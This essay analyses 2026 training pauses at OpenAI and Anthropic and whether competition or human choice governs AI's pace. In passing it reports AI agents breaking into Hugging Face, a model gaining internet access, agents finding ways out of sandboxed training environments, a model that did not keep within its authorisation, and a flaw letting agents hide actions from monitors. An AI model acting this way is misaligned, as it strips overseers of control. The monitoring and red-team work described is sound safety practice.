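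Calling a pause "infeasible" answers the objection from choice differently from calling it "undesirable". If Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible because an authoritarian state would carry on, he is arguing from competition. If he thinks it is undesirable because AI will cure diseases, he is choosing to build AI and would do so even without rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and suspects that he would not. A clear answer would help to establish how much of Anthropic's progress towards superhuman AI is due to competition and how much to its own desire to build it.

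### What the developers stopped

The table lists the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it usually comes late in a model's development. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a lot of data.

| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July attack, and a new model's possible hacking ability |
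| **OpenAI, August** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause | To gather evidence that the safeguards worked |
| **Anthropic, August** | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | To improve security and alignment |
| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
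| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | To strengthen safeguards, with no incident |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for OpenAI's August pause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He wanted the whole industry to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI acted without waiting for an agreement.

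That counts against the strongest version of the argument from competition, that no developer ever holds back alone. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI may have gained more from fixing the problem than from two more weeks of training.

The pause was also partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra that met the new security standards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

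In September OpenAI paused more of its work, but for a shorter time. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it closed.

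OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A competitor that had stopped work out of solidarity and relied on OpenAI's public statements could have held back alone for three weeks. Inspectors monitoring the chips might have noticed the restart much sooner, but no such inspection was in place.

OpenAI also withheld a model from the public. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a companion model by 26 November. The newer model may well be safer, which would mean the decision improved what the public got, but customers waited at most about two months for it.

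Anthropic's November decision to delay model training is better evidence for the critics. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already stopped working on the models' abilities and moved to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

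The pauses of known length are short compared with what Amodei asked for. OpenAI's two general pauses total 25 days, about a fifteenth of one extra year, and Anthropic's six-week pause is about a ninth. So far, competition theorists have been right to predict brief and partial restraint.

### Lasting brakes

Some less dramatic measures could matter more than the pauses because they slow the work for as long as they stay in force. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If the supply of chips is fixed, that leaves about 17 per cent less computing for the work itself.

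The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 per cent in 2026. If the supply of computing grew at that rate and monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed for all work, developers would need roughly $\ln 1.2/\ln 1.77 \approx 0.32$ years, or nearly four months, to catch up with where they would have been. That is longer than OpenAI's two general pauses combined. The real figure is lower, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing in this way and new data centres take time to supply computing power.

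Anthropic has chosen a different way to slow development. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

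Even a 14-day wait after each new model would prevent an intelligence explosion from producing infinitely many generations of AI in a finite time, if everyone observed it. Suppose that a new model takes 90 days to make and that each generation then produces its successor in half the time. Without the wait, the generations take $90 + 45 + 22.5 + \dots$ days, which never adds up to more than 180, so in theory infinitely many of them fit into that period. With the wait, every hundred generations need 1,400 days for waiting alone.

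But progress could still be extremely fast. If each generation doubled the capability of the last, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 doublings a year, an increase of about 67 million-fold. A 90-day wait would allow four, or 16-fold. If AI ever improved itself this quickly, a legislator's choice between 14 and 90 days would therefore matter a great deal. In one respect the calculation overstates how much a wait would slow progress, since an older model could keep working on the next one while the newest was idle. Also, only one company has adopted the rule.

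### How far restraint depended on rivals

Anthropic made its dependence on rivals explicit in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it develops more powerful models. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters of Vinge could cite this change as strong evidence for his view.

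The November delay may fit that policy too. In September, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. A company that is ahead can accept a six-week delay more easily than one that is behind. Amodei disputes that Anthropic holds back only when it has little to lose, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its principles. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to see what Anthropic does when a rival is clearly ahead.

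OpenAI's leaders have also written that caution weakens their competitive position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in the same text OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument that shared standards are essential so that progress does not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

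These statements support the competition theorists' account of the problem and, because both companies are asking for the rules to change, the critics' account of the solution. In the two-developer game, each player has reason to ask for a penalty that applies to both. A company might also ask for rules to look responsible in the meantime, even if the rules are never adopted.

AI developers cooperated to some extent without the threat of a penalty. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A developer that would race regardless of what its rival did would have had no reason to match that commitment. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and thezvi writes that neither company has given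 evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic had floated on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose about 9 per cent on the day it announced the slowdown, according to a CNBC report that Gupta cites. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, suggests why shareholders might like a delay. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and free users, so slower development could raise profits.

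One day's share price is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons. But if investors do reward a leading company for slowing down, competition is less of an obstacle to restraint than Vinge assumed, and the decision is a weaker example of people resisting commercial pressure.

### Spending and the refusal to brake

The pauses took place during a large expansion in AI investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Világgazdaság reports that companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt by early December. The largest cloud companies accounted for $279 billion of it, over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025.

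These sums are part of $N$, the spending on computing in Kurzweil's equations, and they grew even while developers were pausing. Kurzweil can cite them as evidence that people keep investing more as the technology improves. They also make later restraint more expensive, because a company that has borrowed to build a data centre has to pay interest whether or not it trains a model there.

The same debt gives lenders influence over the pace of AI development. According to Világgazdaság, the extra return that investors demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 5.57 percentage points over three months, while the figure for Oracle rose by 1.78 points. If lenders became frightened, AI could slow down much more than it did in any of the pauses. That slowdown would be evidence against a law of growth, because people would have caused it. It would not be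 evidence that anyone was deliberately directing AI, because none of them would have been trying to make it safer.

Governments have mostly declined to slow AI down. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, and the Associated Press quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Officials in Washington could cite China as a reason to refuse. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

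The people who made this choice still had alternatives. Trump could have asked Congress for the speed limit that two of the leading American developers were willing to discuss. Alberto thought the American companies had enough of a lead over China to slow down without losing it. If he was right, competition with China did not force Trump to make this choice, though belief in that competition may have influenced him.

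The two governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

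Some laws already bind AI developers. The European Union can enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models, and Illinois has passed a law providing for audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks. These laws make it harder to hide carelessness, although thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the Californian law and keeps another that it takes more seriously. Amodei's request for a legal limit on the pace of development suggests that these laws do not set one. The new Congress can take up his proposal, when it meets in January 2027, that developers should not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

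Critics of the industry are wary of letting the companies shape such a law. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. For the same reason, he objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a related worry that a slowdown would entrench the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up. Whether it did would depend on the rules. A limit that applied only above the current frontier would let smaller firms catch up, whereas a freeze on all training would preserve the current ranking.

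### Which outcomes changed

None of these decisions has visibly affected *whether* superhuman AI arrives. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A critic can welcome both promises, but neither company has yet had to keep its promise, and it is unclear how anyone would recognise when it had to. OpenAI proposes to measure its models' progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News.

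There is some evidence that people's decisions affected when particular models appeared. Anthropic will start its next model at least six weeks late, and the public never received GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody can observe when these companies would have reached superhuman AI without the pauses. Delaying one model by six weeks need not delay a later one by six weeks, especially if the engineers use the time to fix a problem that would have held them up anyway. Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. In that case, outsiders would see releases slow while the models inside the laboratories improved as fast as before.

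The clearest changes are to the *form* of AI development. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in environments without internet access and uses software to monitor them. If work appears to have crossed a critical security boundary and OpenAI cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, staff are expected to stop the work. Vinge thought competition would favour machines without such restrictions. OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays to its research to add them, and it remained one of the leading developers. Vinge could still prove right if a less careful company overtakes it.

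The pause's effects on results are harder to judge. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI, while testing its defences, found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program many websites use to compress data, and that its disclosure led to a public record of the flaw. The pause therefore made even people who had never heard of it a little safer. But in October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs.
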